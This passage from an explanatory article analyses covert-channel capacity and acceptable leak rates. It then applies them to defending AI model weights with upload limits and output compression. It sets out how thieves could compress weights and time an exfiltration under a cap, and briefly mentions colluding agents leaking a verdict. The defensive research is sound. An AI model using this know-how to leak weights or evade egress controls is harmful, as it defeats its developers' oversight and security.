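Its solution is *x* ≈ 1.03356, which the guide misprints with an extra zero after the decimal point. Since log₂ 1.03356 is about 0.04763 bits per millisecond, the channel's capacity is 47.63 bits per second.

The calculation is only as accurate as the operation times used in it. According to Gligor, between about ten and forty operations can change or reveal a typical Unix channel variable, and the analyst must use the fastest ones that work. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) lists times for an operation that changes the size of a file, which takes 0.4 milliseconds to expand a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink one. Expanding a file this way does not change the number of free disk blocks,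 so an analyst who used the 0.4-millisecond time for a channel that signals through that number would greatly overestimate the channel's speed.

The time it takes to switch between programs is also hard to measure, because other programs may run in between. Gligor recommends repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times with few programs running and taking the smallest value. Results also depend on the processor, the disk and the amount of memory, so others can check the figure only if analysts record the configuration.

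### A simpler formula

In 1988 C. R. Tsai and Gligor had published a quicker method, which uses average times:

B = *b* / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs).

Here *b* is the number of bits per signal, normally 1. T_s is the sender's average time to set the variable, T_r is the receiver's average time to read and reset it, and T_cs is the time for one switch between programs. For the inode table, T_s is 3.05 milliseconds, T_r is 12.1 milliseconds, and the two switches take 6 milliseconds in total. The sum is 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.28 bits per second.

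This total is the average of the four transition times in the table, so the formula gives the rate for a sender who uses 0s and 1s equally often. Any sender can do that, so for a two-state channel like this one the result cannot exceed the capacity. It is only slightly lower here because three of the four transitions take almost the same time. The best code saves a little time by using the 30-millisecond transition for about 22% of the bits instead of 25%.

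The gap widens when one symbol takes much longer to send than the other. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, give an example in which one symbol takes 1 tick and the other takes 30. The best sender uses the quick symbol about 92% of the time, which gives a capacity of about 0.121 bits per tick. Using both symbols equally gives only 0.065. Designers can create this difference in timing by adding a delay only when an operation fails, since this slows down just one of the symbols. An evaluator who then used the simpler formula would underestimate the channel's capacity.

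In Gligor's experience with Secure Xenix, the two methods' results differed by at most 20% when 0s and 1s took similar times to send. He preferred Millen's, partly because the analyst has to write down a realistic sequence of steps, which exposes disagreements about what the sender and receiver must do. He suggested Millen's method for class A1 systems, where the criteria required formal methods.

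Neither calculation suits a variable that can take many values. Unix numbers each new process, traditionally by adding one to the last number used. A sender can signal by starting a chosen number of processes, and the receiver sees how far the numbers have advanced. Shieh points out that this channel has no small, fixed set of states. A sender who packs *n* bits into one signal may have to start as many as 2ⁿ − 1 processes, but switching and reading happen only once. If switching and reading together take 50 times as long as starting a process, Shieh's equations give the highest rate at four or five bits per signal, about three times what an analyst would calculate by assuming one bit per signal.

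### Noise and other users

Both of the guide's methods assume that the sender and receiver have the computer to themselves and need no time to synchronise. On a busy machine, other programs delay the pair and change the variables they are using. Gligor reports that this can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but he tells evaluators to ignore the reduction because it depends on the type of machine and how busy it is, and may disappear. He also ignores synchronisation time because the sender and receiver agree on their procedure privately, so the evaluator cannot predict how long synchronising will take.

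An earlier toy example shows how much can depend on this choice. Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, imagines a machine with a single switch that every user can flip. The receiver can see only its current position. Let *q* be the probability that the other users flip it an even number of times between two observations. The capacity is then

C = 1 − H(*q*) bits per observation,

where H is the entropy of a coin with probability *q*. If the receiver knows or controls what the others do, nothing is uncertain and the capacity is one full bit. If odd and even are equally likely, the sender's flips are lost among the others and the capacity is zero. The machine is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about its users has changed.

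This example also connects capacity with noninterference, the test of whether one user's requests can affect another's replies. Millen proved that if a sender does not interfere with a receiver, no information passes between them, provided that the sender's inputs are independent of everyone else's. The converse is false, because the sender interferes with the switch but may convey nothing if other users are unpredictable enough. Noninterference is the more cautious test because it takes into account other users who might help the receiver.

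Later researchers calculated the effect of noise instead of leaving it out. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, use a general formula for channels whose signals take different times:

C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)] / E(T).

X is what the sender sends, Y is what the receiver gets, and E(T) is the average time per signal. The numerator is the mutual information from the first section. The maximum is over how often the sender uses each signal, and the sender must balance information against time, as in the one-tick and two-tick example. A defender can reduce the rate by adding noise, which lowers the numerator, or by adding delay, which raises the denominator.

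Moskowitz and Miller applied this approach to Millen's two-tick channel on a machine where other users cause random delays. The receiver waits up to two ticks and records a 1 if no reply has come. Other users can delay a reply but cannot speed one up, so errors only turn 0s into 1s. Information theorists call this a Z-channel, after the shape of its diagram.

Moskowitz and colleagues later found the same pattern in processor scheduling and in a ring network, where computers take turns to transmit by passing around a message called a token. In their network of three computers at different security levels, the lowest one measures how long the token takes to return. The middle one can delay the token by sending a permitted message to the highest. Ordinary messages between those two computers also delay the token and can therefore turn a 0 into a 1.

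Their main result reduces the capacity of such a channel to an equation much like Millen's. Suppose that a 0 takes time t₁ and arrives correctly with probability *p*, and that otherwise it arrives as a 1, which takes the longer time t₂. With *q* = 1 − *p*, the capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the positive solution of

*x*^−t₂ + *p* *q*^(*q*/*p*) *x*^−t₁ = 1.

Without noise, the factor *p* *q*^(*q*/*p*) equals 1, and times of one and two ticks give 0.694 bits per tick as before. The capacity falls to about 0.49 if one 0 in ten arrives as a 1, and to about 0.18 if half of them do. Moskowitz and colleagues also proved that the noisy capacity never exceeds the noiseless one, which supports the evaluators' practice of ignoring noise when they want an upper limit for such a channel.

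These calculations depend less on whether a channel counts as storage or timing than on what signals are available and how long each takes. Wray (1992) questioned the traditional division and discussed channels that do not clearly fit either category. Moskowitz and Kang instead classify channels by what the receiver observes. A storage channel gives different responses that all take the same time, a timing channel gives the same response after different delays, and in a mixed channel both the response and the delay vary. The inode table would be a mixed channel by this definition, even though the sender signals through something stored.

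### Using several channels at once

A sender can combine channels. It can change several variables before switching to the receiver, which spreads the switching time over more bits, and in some systems it can use several channels in parallel. For a rough estimate, Gligor suggests setting the switching time to zero in both cases and adding up the rates of channels used in parallel. For the inode table, removing the switching time raises the simple formula's result from 47 to 66 bits per second. The criteria did not require evaluators to consider combinations, although Gligor advised them to.

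Adding the channels' rates can overestimate the total, because the channels may interfere with each other. Shieh describes a Unix operation for creating files that checks three shared variables in a fixed order and stops at the first problem. If the first check fails, the receiver learns nothing about the other two variables. Three variables with two values each would otherwise allow eight signals, or three bits. But this operation has only four possible results, success and three kinds of failure, so each attempt conveys at most two bits.

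Parallel channels can carry more than the sum of their separate rates when there is noise. Shieh regards it as clear that they never can, which is true for the noiseless channels that Shieh analyses. In *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, Browne (1994) constructed a noisy system with two secret input bits and three unclassified output bits. Whatever the inputs are, each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and any two outputs are independent of each other. An analyst who examined the outputs singly or in pairs would correctly calculate a capacity of zero every time.

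The secret inputs affect only how the three outputs are related. For one setting of the inputs, the number of 1s among the outputs is odd about 28% of the time, and for another it is odd 87.5% of the time. A receiver who watches all three outputs can therefore learn more than a quarter of a bit per tick, even though the capacities of the smaller channels add up to zero.

Browne uses the example to separate the question of whether analysts have identified enough channels from the question of how much those channels carry together. He calls a set of channels complete if watching all of them tells the receiver as much about the protected information as watching the system's entire output. A complete set need not include every channel. In his example, a short list that covers all three outputs is complete, while a longer list of more complicated channels is incomplete because it omits the second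 output. But to check for completeness, analysts need a description of everything the receiver can see, which for a large system may be as hard to obtain as the list of channels.

### Channels that do not last

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be misleading for a channel that works only briefly. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is zero, because the same 100 bits are averaged over an ever longer time. In another of their examples, the first bit takes one tick, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate again falls towards zero, even though the sender can transmit four bits without error in 15 ticks.

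Gligor uses the term "transient" for channels that carry a fixed amount of data and then disappear, and advises evaluators to analyse them if the amount is large. Moskowitz and Kang are also concerned about small amounts, since a short message can be very sensitive. They propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It would specify what leakage is tolerable in terms of the message's length, how long it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. They do not set thresholds, which would depend on what the system was protecting.

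### What a capacity figure means

A capacity figure is an upper limit on the long-run rate of an identified channel, and senders usually achieve less. Shieh found that other users and noise made measured rates lower than estimated ones. In many cases, filling a shared resource slowed the computer so much that the test program could not send anything within a second.

The limit applies only to the channel as the analyst has described it. The rate can be higher if the same software runs on a faster computer, or if the sender uses a signal that the analyst left out. Moskowitz and colleagues note that extra symbols can greatly increase the capacity of a noiseless timing channel. For example, the two-state calculation for the inode table assumes that the receiver learns only whether a file opens. If the sender could also vary how long the attempt took, the channel could carry more than 47.63 bits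 per second.

An evaluator could also calculate the inode table's capacity correctly and still overlook a much faster channel on the same machine. Millen wrote in his later retrospective that some hardware channels, such as those that signal through competition for a computer's internal data connections, can carry thousands of bits per second and are almost unavoidable.

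## Setting an acceptable rate

Once evaluators know how fast a covert channel can carry data, someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The TCSEC, nicknamed the Orange Book, set no binding limits but offered guidance in a section titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline classes a channel as "high" if it can exceed 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, on the grounds that a computer shouldn't be called secure if it can leak secrets as fast as a common device normally produces output. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most applications, because many of these are so deep in a system's design that slowing them would be expensive. It also recommends that, wherever possible, systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

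Gligor condenses this into four rules:

- Eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second wherever possible.
- Slow any that remain to 1 bit per second or less, again where possible.
- Audit channels faster than 0.1 bits per second, to deter people from using them.
- Ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits per second.

Gligor's version is stricter than the Orange Book's, which does not recommend eliminating every channel above 0.1 bits per second. Both versions allow a secure system to contain channels faster than 1 bit per second if removing them is impractical.

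Two channels in Secure Xenix show how the rules apply. The inode table channel runs at 47.63 bits per second, so designers would have to slow it almost fiftyfold to meet the limit. The directory channel signals through whether a directory is empty. Gligor's guide gives its capacity as 0.512 bits per second, although the equation printed beside that figure gives 0.744. At either rate, designers who could not remove the channel could keep it, as long as the system could audit its use.

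### Why one limit does not suit every system

Gligor admits that the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second "are not justified based on any specific policy". They reflect a judgement that 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings and that a lower limit may slow the computer too much. The figure of 100 bits per second comes from the speed of old terminals, which is unrelated to how much harm a leak would do. Gligor gives one example in which the limits are far too strict and another in which they are too lax.

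Gligor considers a system that processes classified satellite images of crops, up to 10,000 at a time. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels at 8 bits per pixel, or about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second is a hundred times faster than the Orange Book's threshold for "high", but it needs about three and a half minutes to leak one image. In an hour it can leak up to 18 images, less than 0.2% of the total. Stealing many more would take so long that auditors would probably notice. Gligor concludes that channels of 10,000 bits per second or even faster could be ignored in this system.

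Gligor's reasoning assumes that no image is much more valuable than the others. If one is, a thief who knows which one can steal it in under four minutes. Gligor adds that information about the source of the images may be more secret than the images themselves, and that the system may need separate, trusted software to process it.

Now suppose the system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour login session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in 640 seconds (under 11 minutes), and the thief can use it for the rest of the session. Auditors may well miss a leak this short. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, so that leaking a whole key would take more than eight hours.

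Even that limit is too high, because a thief does not need the whole key. In eight hours, a channel of 0.002 bits per second can leak 57 of the 64 bits, which leaves only 128 possible keys. A computer can try them all almost immediately. A safe limit would have to leave the thief with too many keys to try.

The right limit also depends on who could receive the data. Gligor thinks 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable in a system that handles only "top secret" and "secret" information and cannot leak anything to people cleared for less. The same rate could be unacceptable in a system that also serves users with lower clearances.

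Some channels are also harder to use than their capacity suggests. Processor scheduling could carry 5 to 300 bits per second on the fast workstations of the early 1990s, but a sender has little control over the scheduler, and other programs add noise. The slower directory channel has no noise, so Gligor considers it more likely to be used. However, auditors can recognise the use of a noiseless channel more reliably, which may deter a thief.

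Designers and evaluators cannot know all these circumstances in advance, so Gligor leaves the limits to the officials who approve a system for a particular setting, and recommends building in delays that administrators can adjust.

### From encryption keys to model weights

Gligor's examples rest on a simple division:

time to leak a secret = size of the secret / rate of the channel.

Leaking one terabyte of model weights at 1 bit per second would take 8 × 10¹² seconds, or about 250,000 years. The table applies the same calculation to other secrets and rates. The loan verdict in the table is the yes-or-no fact from the earlier example of colluding agents.

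| Secret | Size in bits | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 10,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan verdict | 1 | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Encryption key | 64 | 11 minutes | 64 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
| One satellite image | 2.1 million | 8 months | 24 days | 3.5 minutes |
| 10,000 satellite images | 21 billion | 6,600 years | 660 years | 24 days |
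| Model weights | 8 trillion | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 25 years |

If the weights were the only secret in a cluster, its operator could tolerate channels far faster than the Orange Book's limits. But a channel slow enough to make stealing the weights take 25 years could still leak a key or a loan verdict almost instantly. The rate in the table must also be the total for all the channels a thief can use. If 10,000 servers each leaked a different part of the weights at 1 bit per second, the theft would take 25 years instead of 250,000. An upload limit caps this total directly because it applies to the data leaving the whole cluster.

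A defender can also divide the size of a secret by the time it must stay safe, which gives the rate at which all of it would leak in that time. That time is how long the secret stays valuable or how long it takes someone to notice and stop the leak, whichever is shorter. Gligor relies on auditors noticing the leak for the satellite images, and on the keys expiring after eight hours.

Noticing a leak quickly helps only if the secret takes a long time to send. An alarm after one hour would interrupt the theft of the weights in every column of the table, but it would come too late to save a key. To protect a one-bit secret for a year, a defender would have to keep the channel below one bit per year, or about 0.00000003 bits per second, which in practice means eliminating the channel.

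### Ways to slow or close a channel

The surest way to close a channel is to stop programs at different security levels from sharing the resource that carries it. Designers can give each level its own part of the memory or its own set of tables. Dividing up memory can slow the computer considerably, because some parts sit idle while others are full. Dividing up the names that Unix programs use to exchange messages slows it very little.

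Some hardware, such as the data connections between processors and memory, cannot be divided among programs. Designers can instead make programs take turns using it, so that only those at the same security level run at the same time. If all the waiting programs have different levels, this leaves every processor but one idle. Gligor suggests letting administrators turn the restriction on only when they need it. Developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with mathematical proofs of isolation between programs, have worked on a broader version called time protection. It is meant to stop programs in one security domain from affecting the timing of programs in another, but was still experimental as of April 2024.

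Designers can sometimes remove the feature that carries the signal. Lampson's billing channel disappears if every user gets the same fixed allowance of computer time, because there is then no variable charge to manipulate. Designers can also report one total charge for each security level. Gligor considers neither option particularly troublesome in practice.

When a channel has to stay, the defender can add noise to it. For example, Gligor says that the channel that signals through the numbers assigned to new Unix processes can carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. If the operating system picks unused numbers at random, the rate can fall to a negligible level with almost no loss of performance. This works only if there are enough numbers to choose from. Otherwise, the system may also have to delay programs when they read the numbers.

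A defender can also run decoy processes, which disturb the sender and receiver as other programs do on a busy machine. According to Gligor, decoys can cut a typical channel's rate by the same 75% at most, but they also slow down legitimate work. The inode table channel would still carry about 12 bits per second, well above the recommended limit.

Delays work best on channels that signal by exhausting a resource, such as the inode table. Legitimate programs rarely receive the resulting error messages, so the system can delay these messages without inconveniencing many users.

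In Gligor's timings for the directory channel, a failed attempt to delete a directory takes 3,020 milliseconds and a successful one takes 180, a gap that suggests a deliberate delay. If both took 180 milliseconds, Millen's equation would give a capacity of about 3.2 bits per second instead of 0.74. The slow failures therefore lower the rate by about 77% and bring it under the recommended limit. The best code limits the reduction by using the slow signal only about a fifth of the time. The rate would fall further if the sender did not adapt in this way.

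Designers can put delays in internal functions that several operations share, or delay each operation separately. For example, five Unix operations can access one variable in the file records through nine routes in the code, and delays in three shared functions cover all nine. But a delay in a shared function has to be long enough for the fastest channel that uses it, so it slows other operations more than necessary. Delaying each operation separately requires more code. It can also be impossible to choose the right delay for each channel, because the same error message may arise from two different resources. With either method, designers have to adjust the delays when the software moves to a faster computer.

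None of this helps much against fast timing channels in hardware, which do not depend on error messages or identifiers. To counter them, Hu, of Digital Equipment Corporation, developed fuzzy time, a set of techniques that adds noise to every clock a program can read, so that the receiver cannot measure the sender's effect precisely. The company built fuzzy time into a security kernel that it designed for its VAX computers to meet the requirements of class A1. Programs saw a clock that ticked at irregular intervals averaging 20 milliseconds, whereas one hardware channel depended on intervals of 1 millisecond. Gligor reports that fuzzy time reduced the VAX system's performance by only 5–6%.

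In theory, fuzzy time still left a usable channel. Trostle (1993) modelled a system with the same average tick and found that a sender could transmit roughly 50 bits per second, or about one bit per tick. That is half the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate, but 50 times its acceptable rate for most applications. Trostle suggested further countermeasures, including a redesign of the scheduler. Fuzzy time is also unsuitable for programs that need an accurate clock. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) considered using it in cloud computing, where different customers' virtual machines share the same hardware. It was unclear whether an idea from the VAX would work there, because the x86 processors have a precise cycle counter.

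Some timing channels use replies that the system needs. A low-level computer that sends messages to a high-level one needs acknowledgements to know that they arrived, but the high-level computer can signal by varying how quickly it acknowledges each message. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz proposed placing a device between the two computers to pass the messages up and control the timing of the acknowledgements. Their design limits the capacity of the timing channel without changing the average delay that the low-level computer sees.

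From class B2 upwards, the TCSEC required developers to test how effective such measures were and document the results. An engineering estimate was enough for a channel's original rate, but according to Gligor, developers had to measure the rate that remained afterwards.

### What became of the requirements

The Common Criteria (1999), the international standard that replaced the TCSEC, kept covert channel analysis but set no numerical limit. Developers had to search for channels that could violate each of a product's information-flow policies, estimate the worst-case capacity of each channel, and describe how someone could exploit it. Evaluators checked selected results by testing.

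The standard had seven levels of assurance, and only the top three required this work. Level 5 required an informal search, and levels 6 and 7 required a systematic one that others could repeat. The standard also defined an exhaustive search, in which developers would have to show that their plan covered every way of exploiting a channel, but no level required it.

A 2005 draft revision of the Common Criteria dropped the separate requirement for covert channel analysis. The *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update* explains that the analysis became part of the general search for vulnerabilities and applied only to products that enforce something like an information-flow policy. One aim of the revision was to cut evaluation work that contributed little to assurance.

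The Common Criteria (2022) still include four requirements for "illicit information flows", another name for covert channels. Whoever writes a product's security specification can choose to limit the capacity of these flows, eliminate some of them, eliminate all of them, or monitor those that exceed a given capacity. The standard leaves the maximum capacity blank for the writer to fill in. This fits Gligor's argument that the limit should depend on how people will use the system. But it also lets a vendor choose a high limit, so a buyer has to check the limit as well as the certificate.

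US government guidance takes a similar approach. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes SC-31, under which an organisation looks for potential covert channels and estimates their maximum rates. CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows that this control is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, the standard sets of controls from which organisations start, so an organisation has to choose to add it. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists an optional addition that requires reducing the rates to "organization-defined values", so the organisation again chooses the limit.

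NIST's guidance recommends covert channel analysis for systems that handle several security levels and for systems where information could cross a security boundary, such as one that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. An inference server is in a similar position. Its operator can follow the same steps, but neither the Common Criteria nor SC-31 recommends a rate.

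## Limiting uploads from the cluster that holds the weights

An upload limit, or egress limit, caps how much data may leave a computing cluster in a given time. It covers everything on the outgoing cable, including answers to customers, logs, error messages and any data a thief has hidden among them. The defender doesn't have to find every covert channel inside the cluster or calculate its capacity, because they all share that cable. The trusted computing base for this guarantee consists only of the device that enforces the cap and the walls around the cluster, so the cap can hold even if a thief controls every server inside.

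In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt points out that model weights take up far more space than the data defenders usually try to protect, such as emails and source code. Customers of a language model mostly need text, which takes up little space. If everything a model wrote in its lifetime came to less data than its weights, a company could cap total uploads just above that amount and still serve its customers. Nobody could then send the weights out over the network while the model was in use. Greenblatt does not claim to have invented the idea, and he says he is not a security expert.

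### Dividing the weights by the rate

The arithmetic is the same division as for an encryption key or a satellite image, with two additions:

time to steal the weights = (size of the weights / compression) / usable rate.

Compression is the factor by which the thief can shrink the weights before sending them. The usable rate is the part of the cap that the thief can fill with stolen data.

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 1,000 GB of weights behind a cap of 800 GB a day. A thief who used the whole cap without compressing the weights would finish in 1.25 days. This cap allows about 74 million bits per second, about 740,000 times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate. A thief who could use only a tenth of the cap would need 12.5 days, but could cut that to about 19 hours by compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size.

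Using the whole cap would mean that no customer got an answer, which somebody would soon notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider a more cautious thief, who collects the data through customer accounts. They calculate the usable rate as

*E* × *N* × *s*,

where *E* is the amount of data the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data. They also assume that the defender has the same probability *p* of catching the thief each day. A theft that takes *T* days then succeeds with probability

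(1 − *p*)^*T*.

If *p* is 5%, for example, a ten-day theft succeeds about 60% of the time and a hundred-day theft about 0.6% of the time. Making the theft take ten times as long therefore cuts the chance of success by a factor of about a hundred. Treating *p* as constant is a simplification, since a thief who sends less each day is probably harder to spot.

### How much a model writes in its lifetime

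Greenblatt's case for upload limits depends on the ratio between a model's total output and its size, which he estimated for a company's most powerful model. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). Greenblatt argued that a company expecting to run a model on vastly more tokens than that would do better to spend more on training. He therefore expected a model to process at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer than in training. Most of the tokens processed in use would be in users' prompts, which come from outside the cluster and don't have to be sent back.

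From this, Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens a model writes might be in the same range as its number of parameters. But his assumptions allow for a much larger ratio. A model that processes as many tokens in use as in training would process 20 per parameter, and a hundred times as many would be 2,000 per parameter. Both figures include prompts, which the model doesn't write. Greenblatt called this ratio his main source of uncertainty and said that AI companies had private data that could narrow it down.

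He also made a rough calculation for GPT-6, which was then two generations away. He took the compressed size of GPT-4 to be 1 TB and assumed that the number of parameters would grow tenfold with each generation, which gave 100 TB for GPT-6. For an enormous workload, he imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. If software could compress this text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. At an uncompressed 2 bytes per token, they would take up 1,600 TB, 16 times the size of the weights. So even with a model this large, the plan would depend on compressing the text.

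Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply ensure that thieves would have to get past a data centre's physical security to take the weights. He gave about a 60% chance that limiting uploads and compressing outputs would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic because companies, particularly OpenAI, had started releasing smaller models that use more computing time on each answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. A small, heavily used model soon outputs more data than its weights contain. This changed his view less than it might have, because a model's reasoning can usually stay inside the data centre and only the final answer has to leave.

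### Output that rivals the weights

More recently, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) assumed in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model's weights take up about 1 TB. On these figures, an upload limit that allowed the provider's normal output would, on its own, delay a thief by about a day.

They base the output figure on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models and that handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At 2 bytes per token, this is 2 TB a day, not the 500 GB they state. They also assume that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, so the corrected estimate is 4 TB a day. But they say the output share is probably below half. If it is a tenth, as a reader suggests in a comment on their article, the corrected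 estimate falls to 0.8 TB, close to their original estimate.

The same reader estimates that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB per day. This estimate starts from Google, which processed about 1 quadrillion tokens in a month in mid-2025, and allows for later growth. If a tenth of those tokens were output, Google was sending out about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB from each of ten data centres. The reader also puts the size of the weights at 1 to 10 TB, based partly on Elon Musk's statements that his company's models Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion parameters. Those would take up 1.5 to 3 TB, depending on how precisely each number is stored. These figures are outsiders' guesses and could easily be several times too high or too low.

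Hardware figures lead to a similar conclusion. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, would write about 1.4 MB of text per second when running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The model's weights take up 1.342 TB at 16 bits per parameter. One group would take about 11 days to write as many bytes of text as the weights contain, and 11 groups, or fewer than 800 GPUs, would take about a day. The estimate uses the high end of current processing speeds, so many real clusters would take longer.

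One response is to give each data centre its own limit. If the 800 GB a day in the earlier example came equally from ten sites, each would need a cap of only 80 GB, and stealing the weights from one site would take 12.5 days. When a reader suggested this, Rinberg and colleagues replied that output was growing fast and that a single data centre might already need to send about 700 GB a day. Separate limits work only against a thief confined to one site. A thief who has captured all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and again finish in 1.25 days.

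The cap also has to leave room for busy periods, and a thief can use that room when traffic is light. Suppose a data centre sends 500 GB on an average day over a cable that can carry twice as much. A thief could use the spare 500 GB each day to steal 1 TB of weights in two days without delaying any customers.

A better limiter allows short bursts but restricts the total over a longer period. In one common design, called a token bucket (the name has nothing to do with language models), permission to send data builds up at a steady rate *r* until it reaches a maximum *b*, and sending data uses it up. The most that can leave in time *t* is then

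*b* + *rt*.

If *r* were 550 GB a day, the thief in this example would have about 50 GB of spare capacity each day and would need nearly 20 days to steal the weights, depending on *b*. But several unusually busy days in a row would force the company to slow its service or raise the limit. The limit also doesn't stop a thief from hiding data in the answers themselves, which a defender can restrict only by checking the answers against the model.

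### Compression by the thief and by the defender

A thief can finish sooner by compressing the weights. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024), reported that thieves could shrink the weights by a factor of up to 16 with little loss of quality, cutting the time needed from months to days. In 2026, Brown and colleagues raised the estimate to a factor of between 16 and 100. In the example of 1,000 GB of weights and a cap of 800 GB a day, a factor of 16 cuts the time from 1.25 days to under two hours, and a factor of 100 cuts it to 18 minutes.

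The evidence is strongest for the lower compression factor. In the main experiment by Brown and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test after roughly 16-fold compression. Their higher figures rest partly on a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how closely that model's compressed weights matched the originals but did not test its performance after compression. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would weaken the protection that upload limits give frontier models.

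However, these factors are relative to the original weights, and companies often run models already compressed two to four times. If a company's 1 TB of weights is such a copy, a thief can shrink it only another four to eight times before reaching 16-fold compression.

To counter this, Greenblatt suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that do not change the model's answers, for example by reordering its artificial neurons. Pieces stolen on different days would then not fit together unless the thief undid each rearrangement. Brown and colleagues studied this idea and ways to make weights harder to compress, but found forensic watermarks the most promising. These are marks in the weights that help the owner show where a stolen model came from. They take few resources to add and are reasonably robust, but they help only after a theft and do not change how long it would take.

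The defender can also compress the outgoing text and lower the cap to match. Greenblatt's plan uses two models: a strong one that needs protection and a weak one that the company can afford to lose. It works as follows:

1. A user's question passes through an outer data centre to an inner one, where the strong model writes an answer.
2. Computers in the inner data centre compress the answer with the help of the weak model.
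3. The compressed answer travels out over the cable with the upload limit.
4. The outer data centre, which has its own copy of the weak model, restores the text and sends it to the user.

The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses few bits for tokens that the weak model can predict. A token that the weak model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about 10 bits. Less data has to leave the cluster when the weak model imitates the strong one better.

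Fabien Roger tested this for Greenblatt's article by training small models to imitate somewhat larger ones. He compressed the answers to less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought that reaching 0.1 bits, the figure in his GPT-6 calculation, would probably require further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tried several compression methods on larger models. On two collections of real conversations with chatbots, arithmetic coding with a general-purpose model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Adding small components trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, halved this to 9%. When a model first rewrote its own answers as briefly as possible, compression reduced answers to mathematics and coding problems to about 3%, but users no longer got the original wording.

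The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, which a large model answers. Only these replies have to cross the cable, at one bit each, because the questions can be reproduced at the large model's end. This reduces the data to between 0.06% and 0.4% of the original, but the result is often worse than the large model's own answer. The method closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the small model and the large one on easier tests, but only 7% to 38% on harder ones. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues say it is not ready for use.

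The table combines both kinds of compression for 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of text a day. The third column gives rounded estimates from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, and the last two columns are those times divided by 16 and by 100.

| Defender's method | Cap per day | Thief does not compress | Thief compresses 16 times | Thief compresses 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
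| Arithmetic coding | 200 GB | 5 days | 7.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| With subject-specific components | 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
| With brief rewriting | 50 GB | 20 days | 30 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Yes-or-no questions (not ready for use) | 4 GB | 250 days | 16 days | 2.5 days |

With the methods that work today, a thief who can compress the weights by a factor of 16 needs at most 30 hours to steal them. That is enough time for security staff to respond to an alarm, but not for a long investigation. The real times could be longer, because the table assumes the thief uses the entire cap. They could be shorter if users ask for text that compresses poorly, since the company would then need a higher cap.

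Compression also makes it harder to inspect traffic at the cable, because well-compressed text and compressed weights both look like random data. The defender would have to decompress the text before checking it. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed such a check, in which a language model flags outgoing text that is too improbable. The filter catches raw weights, but it can miss a message hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. If the company let through only 1 GB of unchecked data a day, stealing 2 TB of weights as unchecked data would take 2,000 days, or less if the thief compressed them.

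Text is also the easiest kind of output to limit. Karvonen expected images and audio to be harder and suggested using weak models to compress them too.

### Limits in use and in draft standards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These were among more than 100 security measures. Most of the measures, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, follow common practice elsewhere. Anthropic says in its accompanying report that the measures protect the weights against non-state attackers.

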